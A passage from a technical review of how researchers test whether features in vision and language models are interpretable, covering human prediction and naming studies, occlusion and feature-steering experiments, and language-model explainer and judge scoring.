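The automated score also makes it easy to test whether SAEs make vision models easier to interpret. In InceptionV1, Zimmermann and colleagues chose a layer whose units had an average score of 0.912, and SAE features trained on it scored about the same. In a ResNet-50 layer that started at 0.854, SAE features reached as high as 0.922. This suggests that SAEs help more when the original units are harder to interpret, though two layers aren't enough to establish a pattern. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) also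 cites earlier work that found combinations of units more interpretable, on average, than single units.

Besides judging an SAE feature by its visual coherence, researchers can test how well a written description predicts its activations. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted this test from work on language models. They divide each image into patches and have a captioning model describe every patch. A language model receives the captions and activations for five strongly activating images and writes a description of the feature. A language model then uses the description to predict the activation of each patch in five other strongly activating images and five random ones. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is the feature's explanation score.

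Chiaburu and colleagues trained SAEs on three image models and compared the explanation score with the usual measures of SAE quality, such as reconstruction error, sparsity and a similarity-based measure called the Monosemanticity Score. These measures didn't correlate with one another or with the explanation score, so an SAE that does well on one may do poorly on another. The team concludes that no single measure of this kind is enough to show that people can interpret an SAE's features.

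They checked their explanation score in a user study, but the score depends on the captions. If a feature responds to a texture that the captions omit, the language model has no information about the texture, and the feature gets a low score even if people could recognize the pattern immediately. The team found that patch size had a large effect on the quality of the descriptions. The test also uses only strongly activating and random images, so a description could score well without being accurate for moderate activations.

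## Asking people to point to a feature and to name it

In the forced-choice task, participants could sometimes find the right query image by ruling out the wrong one. In their 2026 study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues measured how much this helps. They then replaced the task with one in which people point to where a feature fires and another in which they describe it in words.

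### Beating chance without the top images

The control experiment used units from two networks in the nine-model study, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. The team replaced the high-activating reference images with photographs that ranked near the middle for each unit, around 25,000th out of 50,000. These show little or nothing about what activates the unit, so participants who relied on them should have been right half the time.

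For ResNet-50, 62 people chose correctly on 60.0 percent of 2,480 trials, and for ViT-B/32, 46 people chose correctly on 53.6 percent of 1,840 trials. The margins of error were about 2 points, so both scores were significantly above 50 percent.

The low-activating images hadn't changed, so people could still work by elimination. If those images showed that a unit didn't respond to corn, for example, a participant could reject a query image of corn.

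Elimination helped more with ResNet-50 than with ViT-B/32, so their original scores of 83 and 80 percent are hard to compare. ResNet-50 scored 23 points above its own baseline and ViT-B/32 scored about 26 points above its own, which reverses their ranking.

The reversal depends on the method of correction, however. ViT-B/32 starts from a lower baseline and so has more room to improve. The earlier correction for guessing takes this into account. With the baseline rate b in place of 50 percent, an accuracy of a means that participants recognized the answer on a share k of trials, where

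k = (a − b) / (1 − b)

This comes to 57.5 percent for ResNet-50 and 56.9 percent for ViT-B/32, so they are nearly tied. ResNet-50's lead disappears under either correction, but there is little evidence that ViT-B/32 is better.

### Pointing to where a feature fires

In the first of the new tasks, participants study one feature and then click the spot in a new photograph where they expect it to fire. They get only one new photograph, so they can't answer by ruling out another. To study the feature, they see a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps come from RISE, a method that repeatedly covers random parts of an image and records how the activation changes.

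The team makes a RISE heatmap of the new photograph as well and uses it to score the click. Let p be the share of pixels that are no hotter than the clicked one, and let p_μ be the share that are no hotter than the photograph's average. The score is

s = 0.5 · p / p_μ, if p is less than p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

For example, a feature might fire on traffic lights, and 70 percent of the pixels in a street scene might be no hotter than average. A participant who clicks on the traffic light, at a pixel in the 94th percentile, would score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.30, or 0.9. A click on the road, at the 35th percentile, would score 0.5 × 0.35/0.70, or 0.25.

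Colin and colleagues call this score localizability and define 0.5, the score for a pixel of average heat, as chance level. This definition puts features with small and large active areas on the same scale, but random clicks wouldn't necessarily average 0.5. In the street scene, random clicks would average 0.4 because most pixels are cooler than average.

### Describing a feature in words

In the second task, other participants see the same kind of explanation, write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues first called the property this task measures "nameability" and later "semanticity". They score the descriptions in two ways.

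Plausibility measures how well a description fits the nine photographs. The team crops each photograph around the hottest point of its heatmap. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, then converts the description and each crop into a list of numbers. The plausibility score is the average cosine similarity between the description's list and each crop's list. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with images of a different feature averaged 0.19.

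The crops are included so that more detailed descriptions score higher. For one feature, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" scored the same on full photographs, but the longer description scored higher on the crops.

Agreement measures how similarly different people describe the same feature. A language model converts each description into a list of numbers, and the team averages the similarity over all pairs of descriptions. People can agree on a description that is wrong, so the team uses agreement alongside plausibility.

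### Six models compared

Two of the six models, ViT-S and ViT-B, are vision transformers trained to classify labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, meant for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP on images paired with text. All the models are about the same size except ViT-S, which is smaller.

The team trained an SAE on the last layer of each model because tests of single neurons can miss differences between models. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of *Local vs Distributed Representations*, had compared ResNet-50 with an older network, VGG16. ResNet-50 was easier to interpret, but only when participants saw learned directions instead of neurons.

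To choose comparable features, the team picked one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories. For each model, they took the three features that contributed most to classifying each photograph. This gave each model 1,677 trials, covering between 545 and 1,305 distinct features. A pilot study had suggested that testing more features gives a more stable average for a model than testing the same ones repeatedly. The results are therefore much more informative about whole models than about any single feature.

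The team analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants who passed its checks. Colin, Oliver and Serre, in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a short paper on the clicking task alone, give the figures in the last two rows of this table:

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability (%) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
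| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 78.2 | 78.9 | 84.0 | 83.9 | 78.2 | 80.0 |
| Coarse alignment with people (%) | 47.5 | 50.6 | 41.9 | 43.3 | 50.7 | 40.8 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. The two tasks ranked the models similarly, and correlations between the three measures ranged from 0.80 to 0.84. Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than supervised models of the same size.

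But ViT-B is the only supervised model of its size in the study, so the result could partly reflect something particular to that network. ViT-S led CLIP and DINOv3 by less than a point on localizability. When the team rescored the same clicks with a different heatmap method, HSIC, ViT-B stayed first but ViT-S fell below both CLIP and DINOv3.

Two other checks supported the main result. When the team retrained the SAE from a different random start, only 50 to 84 percent of a model's features had a close match in the new SAE. Counting only those features changed localizability by at most about 3 points, and both supervised models still ranked highest. The team also rescored the descriptions with six other image-text models, and the supervised models had the two highest plausibility scores every time. SigLIP ranked last even when SigLIP was the scoring model.

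### What predicted a model's scores

The features of more capable models weren't more interpretable. ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of −0.48 with localizability and −0.60 with plausibility. Neither correlation was statistically significant, and the team describes capability and interpretability as unrelated.

Six models are too few to establish that. A correlation across six points has to be stronger than about 0.81 to reach significance, so the study could easily miss a moderate one. The correlation of −0.48 is almost the same as the one Zimmermann and colleagues found in their automated study of 835 models. The new results are compatible with a real tendency for more accurate models to be somewhat harder to interpret, and they count against the hope that interpretability improves automatically with capability.

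Locality, or how concentrated a feature's heatmap is, was the best predictor. The team measured it with

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where x is the list of heatmap values, n is the number of pixels, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 0 if the heat is uniform and 1 if it is all on one pixel. A model's average H had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

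A feature that fires on a dog's ear should be easier for people to interpret than one that fires across half the scene, but part of the relationship may come from the method. Participants saw the heatmaps, and a concentrated heatmap is a more useful hint. The plausibility score uses crops that cover less than a fifth of a photograph, which may miss much of what activates a diffuse feature. The agreement score doesn't use heatmaps, so its correlation of 0.82 is the most convincing of the three.

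The other successful predictor was how closely a model agrees with people about which images are similar. Researchers test this by showing three images and asking which is the odd one out. Coarse comparisons involve very different things, such as a buffalo, a spider and grass, while fine ones might involve two species of butterfly. On one coarse dataset, agreement with people's choices correlated at about 0.85 with all three interpretability measures. On a second coarse dataset, the correlations were weaker and not significant. Agreement on fine comparisons didn't predict interpretability, and neither did a measure of whether models rely on the same parts of an image as people do.

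The study reports 33 correlations of this kind, including those in its appendices. Seven looked significant, when chance alone would produce one or two. Locality and coarse similarity may also be correlated in these models, as the team acknowledges, so it's unclear whether training a model to improve either would make its features easier to interpret.

### Confident descriptions

People were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, but DINOv2 came last on localizability and agreement, and second to last on plausibility. Across the study, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30).

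DINOv2's lead in average confidence was only 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The weak correlations matter more, because they suggest that a researcher's confidence in a label is little evidence that the label is right. Borowski and colleagues had found the opposite mismatch, in which people predicted correctly from synthetic images that many of them didn't find intuitive.

Colin and colleagues use confidence to separate two kinds of failure. Low confidence and low agreement suggest that a feature is ambiguous, while high confidence and low plausibility suggest that people have misinterpreted the feature. The second pattern could also appear when CLIP fails to recognize a good description, for example of a subtle texture. They acknowledge that an external model can't provide a feature's true meaning.

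### What the two tasks leave untested

Colin and colleagues always showed participants the synthetic image, the photographs and the heatmaps together, so we can't tell from their study which of them helped. The heatmaps may have helped a lot, since they mark the relevant part of every photograph. An ordinary display of top-activating examples without such marks could be considerably less useful.

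Also, no group clicked on the new photographs without seeing an explanation. Such a group might do well, because people tend to click on the main object and the selected features all mattered for classification. The instructions warned that a feature might not concern the main object, but without this group we can't tell how well people would score by clicking on the main object anyway. Borowski and colleagues included a condition without reference images for this reason.

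The heatmap only estimates where the feature fires. To check it, the team treated the hottest point of each HSIC heatmap as a click and scored it against the RISE heatmap. The median scores were between 0.89 and 0.95, so the two methods largely agree about the most important area. They agree less about the rest of the image, where many human clicks land, and people's scores fell by 6 to 14 points under HSIC.

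Participants had to predict where the feature fires in a new image, but they never had to decide whether it fires at all, because the task assumes that it does. Someone who believes that the dog-fur unit in InceptionV1 detects dogs' heads could click on a furry head and get a high score without ever having to predict whether the unit fires on the spoon.

Plausibility doesn't test prediction, because it compares a description with the same nine photographs that the participant saw. A similar score for text would rate "contracts" as an excellent description of the imaginary contracts feature.

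### From a good name to a prediction

Chiaburu and colleagues ran a user study to check their automated explanation score. People named a feature and then used the name to predict its activations. The study covered two SAE features from DINOv2, one for tree branches and one for water. Participants saw five strongly activating photographs, each divided into 16 squares marked low, medium or high. After describing the feature, they marked the squares of ten new photographs, five strongly activating and five random.

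Of the 16 people whose answers were counted, most correctly identified branches and water. But the average correlation between their predictions and the real activations was only 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. One participant could see what separated low from medium activations on the water feature, but not medium from high. A language model that worked from written captions of the squares did better, with correlations of 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water.

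A more specific description seemed to help. The feature was inactive everywhere in six of the new photographs. The researchers found that the seven participants who recognized all or nearly all of these cases had written more detailed descriptions than the others. The study is too small to give reliable averages, and it excluded people whose descriptions were very vague. But it shows that people can find the right word for a feature and still predict its activations only moderately well.

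### Names for synthetic images

An older experiment tested whether people could name what they saw in synthetic images alone. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) studied AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They used a learned image generator to make 100 images for each of 3,299 units. Five or six people looked at each set, said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common, and named it if so.

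Some of the units were in the output layer, where each unit corresponds to a known category. The others were in two hidden layers.

| | Hidden layer conv5 | Hidden layer fc6 | Output layer fc8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 21.7% | 21.0% | 71.2% |
| Units with at least 80% "yes" answers | 4.3% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
| Agreement on the name, for those units | 89.5% | 80.4% | 96.5% |
| Name matches category of strongest photograph, for those units | 34.1% | 23.3% | 95.4% |

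When people agreed on a name for an output unit, the name was nearly always correct. They also agreed on names for hidden units, but those names usually didn't match the photograph that activated the unit most strongly, so agreement is weak evidence that a name is right. The mismatch figures come from a small number of units, with only about 11 in conv5.

Participants were told to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so even a clear curve detector would have counted as a failure. The low rate of "yes" answers therefore doesn't show that the other hidden units were meaningless.

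Gale and colleagues also examined units whose top photographs seemed easy to name. For one unit in fc6, 59 of the 60 photographs that activated it most showed Monarch butterflies. Those 59 were only 5 percent of the 1,241 Monarch photographs in the data, and 72 others didn't activate the unit at all. At least 82 percent of the Monarch photographs scored above a lower threshold, chosen to separate Monarchs from everything else as well as possible, but more than 99 percent of the photographs above that threshold showed something else. The label "Monarch butterfly" therefore has either very low recall or very low precision, depending on the threshold.

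AlexNet is an old network, and newer methods make synthetic images that are easier to name. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) creates images whose activations inside the network are distributed like those of real photographs. In its study of 58 people, the names participants gave to VITAL images of output categories were much closer to the true category than the names they gave to MACO images. VITAL uses photographs of the category as its guide, which makes this result less surprising. For hidden units, participants only rated how well the images matched strongly activating photographs, so the study doesn't update Gale and colleagues' result for those units.

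Görgün and colleagues also ran a forced-choice test with 42 people and nine hidden units from ResNet-50. Participants were right 95 percent of the time with VITAL images and 89 percent with MACO images. They were also more confident with VITAL, so higher confidence accompanied higher accuracy here, but the test compared kinds of image rather than individual descriptions.

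## Predicting what happens when the input or the feature is changed

In the image experiments so far, people made predictions about unaltered photographs, so they could do well while being wrong about what causes the activation. Suppose a unit responds only to eyes, but a participant believes it responds to the whole face. If hair hid the eyes in 20 out of 1,000 photographs of dogs' faces, the participant would still be right about 98 percent of them. But if somebody covered the eyes in all 1,000, the participant would expect the unit to keep responding and be wrong every time.

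Someone who knows what causes an activation should be able to predict what happens when part of the input changes. In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues used this idea to test the claim that synthetic images isolate the causes of an activation. On the study's project page, they describe a popular example of the claim, which was that synthetic images could show whether a unit responds to a dog's whole face or just to an eye. If the claim is right, people who look at synthetic images should predict the effects of changes better than people who look at photographs.

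### Two copies of one photograph

Each trial starts with a photograph that strongly activates a unit in InceptionV1. Two copies of it appear below, each with a square covering a different part. A program tried every position for the square and kept the two that left the unit's activation lowest and highest. The participant tries to choose the copy that activates the unit more strongly. This is simpler than counterfactual simulation because people choose between two changes instead of inventing one.

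For example, if a unit responds to dogs' faces, one copy might hide the face and the other a patch of grass. A participant who has worked out from the reference images that the face matters will choose the copy that hides the grass.

The team tested 18 randomly chosen units, two from each of nine layers. Each of the five conditions had 50 crowd workers, who each saw only one kind of reference image.

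| Condition | Nine reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Feature visualizations made with the 2017 recipe | 67% |
| Natural | The unit's top-activating photographs | 66–67% |
| Mixed | Five photographs and four feature visualizations | 66–67% |
| Blurred | Photographs with everything blurred except the most activating square | 66–67% |
| None | No reference images | 60% |

The paper's abstract gives 68 percent for synthetic images, but the margins of error are 3 to 5 points, so the difference is unimportant. People did significantly better with any of the four kinds of reference image than with none, and the four kinds did not differ significantly from each other. Synthetic images gave people some useful information, but no more than photographs did.

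The improvement over having no images was also small. With a baseline of 60 percent, the earlier correction for guessing implies that people got the answer from the reference images on about 18 percent of trials.

In the plain prediction task, which the team repeated with other crowd workers, photographs beat synthetic images by 84 percent to 65 percent. That lead disappeared in the occlusion task. One likely reason is that the plain task shows two different scenes, so people can choose the one that looks more like the reference photographs. In the occlusion task both options show the same scene, so general resemblance doesn't help much.

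The blurred photographs showed people which part of each reference image mattered most, but participants did no better with them than with ordinary photographs. Knowing where the important part was in nine reference images evidently didn't make it much easier to find in a new one.

Lack of effort or skill doesn't explain the low scores. The study's two first authors, who had designed the task, also answered every trial in every condition. They scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, even though they saw the same images repeatedly.

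Accuracy varied more between units than between kinds of reference image. People scored close to or just above chance on most units, clearly below chance on one, and much higher on a few, including one that apparently responded to yellow and black patterns. They tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

### Rules that ignore the reference images

People without reference images were right 60 percent of the time, so the photographs must contain clues. To find out how well someone could do using only such clues, the team tested several simple rules. One was to choose the copy in which the photograph's main object was less hidden. Another was to choose the copy whose square covered the more uniform area, such as blue sky. These two rules each scored 63 percent, within 4 points of participants who had reference images.

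The object rule's 63 percent is the average of separate scores for three researchers, who each judged which copy hid more of the main object. When the team used the majority's judgement instead, the rule scored 70 percent, higher than any group of crowd workers. In 58 of the 180 trials there was no clear main object or no clear majority, so the team chose at random. If half of those choices were right, the rule was right on about 80 percent of the other trials.

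The object rule works because a classifier's units often respond to something on the main object. The rule draws on general knowledge about classifiers and photographs, and would give the same answer for every unit. A score of 67 percent therefore doesn't show that participants understood the particular unit.

Participants may not have followed these rules, however. The team measured agreement between pairs of participants, and between participants and rules, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Among the rules, participants agreed most with one that kept visible whatever people are most likely to look at. But no average agreement exceeded 0.40, so people's choices were partly systematic and partly individual.

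### What covering a square can't test

Each square was 90 pixels wide and covered about 16 percent of the image. In a close-up of a dog, a square that hides an eye also hides much of the face around it. Someone who thinks the unit responds to eyes and someone who thinks it responds to faces would then choose the same copy. The experiment therefore couldn't reliably test the distinction that synthetic images were supposed to clarify. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that using a fixed size limits how precisely the squares can cover the important part of an image.

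Covering part of an image also tests whether that part affects the activation, but not which of its properties matters. For the InceptionV1 unit that seemed to respond to dog fur, covering a furry head would lower the activation whether the unit responded to heads or to fur. Distinguishing these explanations would require a different edit, such as removing the dog's fur or adding the fur to another object, like a spoon.

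A grey or brown square could also disturb the network in ways unrelated to the content it hides. The team compared the network's top five predictions before and after the change and found overlap for 97.8 percent of images, so a large disturbance is unlikely. But the photographs all came from the 20 that activated each unit most strongly, so the experiment doesn't show how well people predict the effects of changes at moderate activations.

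### Whether better synthetic images help

In 2023, Fel and colleagues ran a similar experiment and analysed answers from 174 people in four groups. One group saw images made with the 2017 method, one saw ordinary MACO images, one saw MACO images with a mask that faded the less important areas, and one saw no reference images.

In a pilot study with 42 people, the researchers placed the squares the original way. Participants without reference images were right 83 percent of the time, because one of the squares often covered only background. For the main experiment, the researchers moved that square onto another object in the photograph or a different part of the same object. This made it harder to succeed by choosing the copy in which the object was more visible.

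Better images led to more correct answers. The odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high with ordinary MACO images as with no images, and about twice as high with masked ones. If people without images were right 60 percent of the time, they would be right about 79 percent of the time with ordinary MACO images and 75 percent with masked ones. People also did significantly better with MACO images than with images from the 2017 method, which had no significant advantage over no images.

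But the units in this experiment were much easier to explain than those in the 2021 study. They came from the output layers of three classifiers, where each unit stands for a known class, such as broccoli, llama or computer mouse. A participant who recognized broccoli in the synthetic images knew which part of the photograph to look for. A researcher could have given the participant the same information by naming the class. The result shows that people can recognize objects in MACO images, but not that these images reveal what activates hidden units, whose meaning nobody knows in advance.

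The study also had no group with photographs as reference images, so it is unclear whether MACO images are better than top-activating photographs for predicting the effect of a change.

### Changing the feature and rebuilding the image

Researchers can also change the feature itself and see how the picture changes. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (*From Activation to Intervention*, 2026) developed a way to do this for SAE features in image models. They were interested in features that fire on nearly the same parts of the same photographs but represent different properties, such as the presence of a pattern and its density. Top-activating examples can't distinguish such features, even when the examples mark where each feature fires.

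The image model divides a photograph into 256 patches and represents each one as a list of numbers. To strengthen or weaken a feature, the method changes the list for a patch from h to

h′ = h + (γ − 1) · z · w

where z is the feature's activation on that patch, w is the feature's direction and γ is the chosen strength. With γ at 1 nothing changes, with γ at 0 the feature's contribution disappears, and with γ at 2 it doubles. The method changes only the patches where the feature is most active, taking enough of them to account for 80 percent of its total activation. A separate network, trained to turn the model's representations back into pictures, then rebuilds the whole image.

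In one example, the photographs that activated a bird feature most and least suggested that it was related to pale tail feathers, but they also fitted other explanations, such as the tail's pose or whether the bird was flying. Strengthening the feature in the rebuilt images turned the tail whiter, which supports a more specific description.

To test whether such images help, the team chose 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and image model, and five pairs of new photographs for each feature. The image model represented the two photographs in each pair similarly, but the feature's activation on one was less than 15 percent of its activation on the other. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, had to choose the photograph with the higher activation, and no people took part. The table shows GPT-5.6-Terra's accuracy for features from DINOv3 on two sets of bird photographs (NABirds and CUB),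 one set of cars, and ImageNet.

| Evidence given to the judge | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description based on top examples | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top examples | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top examples and rebuilt images | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top and low-activation examples | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| Top and low-activation examples and rebuilt images | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

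Low-activation examples were the easiest addition to collect and helped most. On NABirds, they raised accuracy by 6.7 points, and adding rebuilt images as well raised it by another 1.8. Low-activation examples also helped on every other dataset, and with features from a second image model, SigLIP 2. Catalogues that show only a feature's top examples leave them out.

Rebuilt images didn't always help. With DINOv3 features on ImageNet, adding them to the top examples lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, and adding them to both kinds of example lowered it by 0.7. With SigLIP 2 features on ImageNet, they raised accuracy by about half a point. Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's categories are broader, which makes the right photograph easier to identify without rebuilt images. That could explain why the images add little, but not why they lowered the judge's accuracy with DINOv3.

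The rebuilt images are also unreliable. When the team ran them back through the image model, the feature's activation had moved in the intended direction only 64.4 percent of the time. In the other cases, viewers might have been seeing side effects of the change.

The best NABirds score of 74.8 percent means that the judge recognized the answer on only about half of the trials, after correcting for guessing. The study had no condition without an explanation, so some of that success may have come from general clues in the photographs, as it did in the occlusion experiments. The matched pairs should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

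The judge also received the changes only as evidence for predictions about ordinary photographs, and never had to predict the effect of a change. The results therefore show that this evidence can improve such predictions, but not that the judge had identified what caused the activations.

Much of the benefit disappeared when the judge received only a written description. In a smaller test with 200 NABirds features, the judge was 72.9 percent accurate with the full set of images and 67.1 percent accurate with a one-sentence description written from the same images. It was about as accurate, at 67.3 percent, with descriptions written without the rebuilt images. A one-sentence description may be too short to include the extra detail in the rebuilt images.

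### Features driven from elsewhere in the image

Gu and colleagues marked the patches where each feature fired and changed the feature only there. In a vision transformer, however, a feature may fire at one patch because of something in another part of the image. The model's attention layers pass information between patches, so by the later layers a patch of floor can carry information about an object on the other side of the image.

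*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) reports examples of CLIP features that activate most strongly on one part of an image because of another part. One feature, named "Despair", had its highest activation on a patch of background floor, but tracing the activation back to the input showed that it came mainly from some spilled pills. According to the paper, the feature fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. Someone who looked at the highlighted patch would probably predict that covering the floor would turn the feature off and that covering the pills would make no difference.

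Their method traces the feature's activation backwards through the network and divides the credit for it among the patches of the original image. To check the result, the team started with a blank image and put back patches from the photograph one at a time. If the credited patches drive the feature, adding them first should restore the activation quickly. Across the model's layers, this restored the activation faster than first adding the patches where the feature was most active.

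To estimate how common such features are, the researchers inspected the first 100 SAE features in each layer by hand. They found few cases before the ninth layer, all involving the class token, an extra list of numbers that summarizes the whole image and has no position in it. The share peaked at about 14 percent in layer 22, so the highlighted patch was a reasonable guide for most of the features they inspected. The researchers acknowledge that their judgements were subjective, but it makes sense that such features are more common in later layers, which have had more opportunity to mix information.

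*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026), a follow-up, describes a feature in layer 22 whose highlighted patches seemed arbitrary. The researchers traced it back to three round objects in one photograph, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, and concluded that it represented the number three. No single patch could have shown this, because the property belongs to the group.

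The later paper calls its results "attributional evidence", a more cautious term than the "causal" in the earlier paper's title. Dividing credit among patches produces an estimate of what drives a feature, and different methods gave different results in the restoration test. That test changes the input, but its partly blank images are unlike ordinary photographs. Neither paper includes a test of whether people can use the traced regions to predict how a feature would respond to a new image or to a change.

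Gu and colleagues found a related kind of feature while studying the class token in DINOv3. In all three bird examples they broke down, the patch feature that contributed most fired more weakly on the bird than on the background. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) calls such features "Elsewhere" detectors and reports that classification in DINO models relies on them. A display of the strongest patches would suggest that the feature represents background, but Gu and colleagues think it helps the model represent the presence of an object.

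A heatmap can show either where a feature fires or which parts of the image affect it, and readers need to know which. The RISE heatmaps in Colin and colleagues' pointing task showed which parts of the image affected the feature. Gu and colleagues used heatmaps of where the feature fires, and their method would probably have altered the floor in a picture that activated the "Despair" feature.

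## Text examples, human raters and language-model judges

More than 1,900 people took part in the nine-model image study. There seems to be no experiment of similar size in which people study the top-activating passages for a language-model feature and predict which new passages will activate it. Most of the evidence about text comes from language models, and researchers have asked small groups of annotators to check the models' work. Researchers have also collected ratings of text features and interviewed a few users.

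The image results may not apply to text. People can compare nine photographs at a glance, but they have to read passages one at a time, which makes it harder to match them by general resemblance. However, displays of text features usually mark the tokens on which the feature fires, and many features fire on a single word that is easy to spot.

### Studies with people

For *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowd workers rated how interpretable a language model's features were. They saw each feature's top-activating tokens, some example passages, and the output tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers removed the feature. SAE features received significantly higher ratings than neurons. Random SAE features averaged 52.8, while the features that mattered most for a task based on short biographies averaged 81.5.

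These ratings measure how clear the examples look. The workers often grouped passages by subject, as in "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. Someone who made this mistake might find a feature very clear and then wrongly expect it to fire throughout a political speech.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* includes a small user study of SAEfarer, a tool for looking up the features of a text classifier. Five PhD students who worked on interpretability explored a news classifier for 30 minutes and then gave interviews. The study didn't score any predictions, but it revealed problems with short examples. SAEfarer showed only a few tokens around the most activating one, which was sometimes too little for the students to understand the feature. Pasting a snippet back into the tool could also produce different activations, because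 text outside the snippet had influenced the original ones. Whole photographs avoid this second problem because they contain everything that determines an image unit's activation.

In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the text experiment most similar to the image experiments. They were developing a new way to train SAEs and wanted to check the language model that scored their features. Three annotators each studied 30 features from Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they read passages with the activating tokens highlighted, wrote a one-sentence description, and chose which of 15 new passages would activate the feature. Each annotator made 450 predictions in total. GPT-5-mini made the same kind of predictions from descriptions written by a language model.

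People and GPT-5-mini gave the same answer 97.3 percent of the time. The study doesn't report how often people were right, but GPT-5-mini was right about 92 percent of the time on similar features in the main experiment. If it did equally well on these 30 features, people were right between about 89 and 95 percent of the time.

The passages seem to have been easy, which makes this result less impressive. In one example from the study's appendix, the feature's strongest activations were on words such as "round" and "circular". Of the 15 new passages, five clearly mentioned something round and nine had nothing to do with shape. Only one was difficult, because it used "round" for a stage of a sports championship. The test therefore resembles the easy version of the image task.

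People and GPT-5-mini agreed less about which features were easier to predict. The correlation between their scores for individual features averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three annotators.

### How a language model writes and scores a description

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced the automated procedure that most later work follows, and applied it to about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model. A language model, the explainer, reads a feature's top-activating passages and writes a short description. A judge, also a language model, then uses the description to predict activations on new passages. The score measures how well these predictions match the real activations. Chiaburu and colleagues' test for image features follows the same pattern.

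Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 as both the explainer and the judge. Their judge predicted an activation for every token, which takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two tests that take less compute, detection and fuzzing, in which the judge outputs only yes or no.

| Score | What the judge sees | What the judge predicts |
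|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A passage | The activation at every token |
| Detection | A passage | Whether the feature fires anywhere in it |
| Fuzzing | A passage with some tokens marked | Whether the marked tokens fit the description |

Suppose the description is "words for round or circular shapes" and a test passage contains the words "two big round holes in". The feature's activations on these five words are 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0.

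In simulation, the judge might predict 0, 1, 9, 3 and 0 on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predictions p:

r = Σ(a_t − ā)(p_t − p̄) / √( Σ(a_t − ā)² · Σ(p_t − p̄)² )

where t runs over the tokens and ā and p̄ are averages. Here r is 0.95. The judge loses a little for expecting some activity on "holes", but nothing for using a different scale. A real score combines all the tokens from all the test passages.

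In detection, the judge should answer "yes" because the feature fires somewhere in the passage. In fuzzing, the test would mark the word "round", and the judge should again answer "yes". The test would also include passages that don't activate the feature, with other words marked, and the judge should answer "no" for those.

Researchers often report detection and fuzzing results as balanced accuracy:

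balanced accuracy = ½ (share of activating items accepted + share of other items rejected)

If a test has 20 activating passages and 5 others, a judge that always answers "yes" is right 80 percent of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50 percent.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, illustrate why tests of rare features need activating passages as well as random ones. They imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and fires on about 0.01 percent of tokens. If its activations were spread evenly, about three quarters of test sets with twenty random 128-token passages would contain none. Almost any description would pass on those sets, including one that mentioned only Socrates.

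When OpenAI announced the first results (reposted by AI Singapore, 2024), it acknowledged that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly and that GPT-4's were worse than people's. Scores improved when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and then revised its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, sampled 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons and found an average simulation score of only 0.16. That score isn't directly comparable with the 92 percent accuracy that Jin and colleagues report, which comes from newer models, SAE features and a detection test.

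### High scores for wrong descriptions

A small group of GPT-2 XL neurons did score well. About 1,700, or 0.6 percent, had simulation scores of at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues drew their sample of 300 from these. Besides precision and recall, they calculated the F1 score, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

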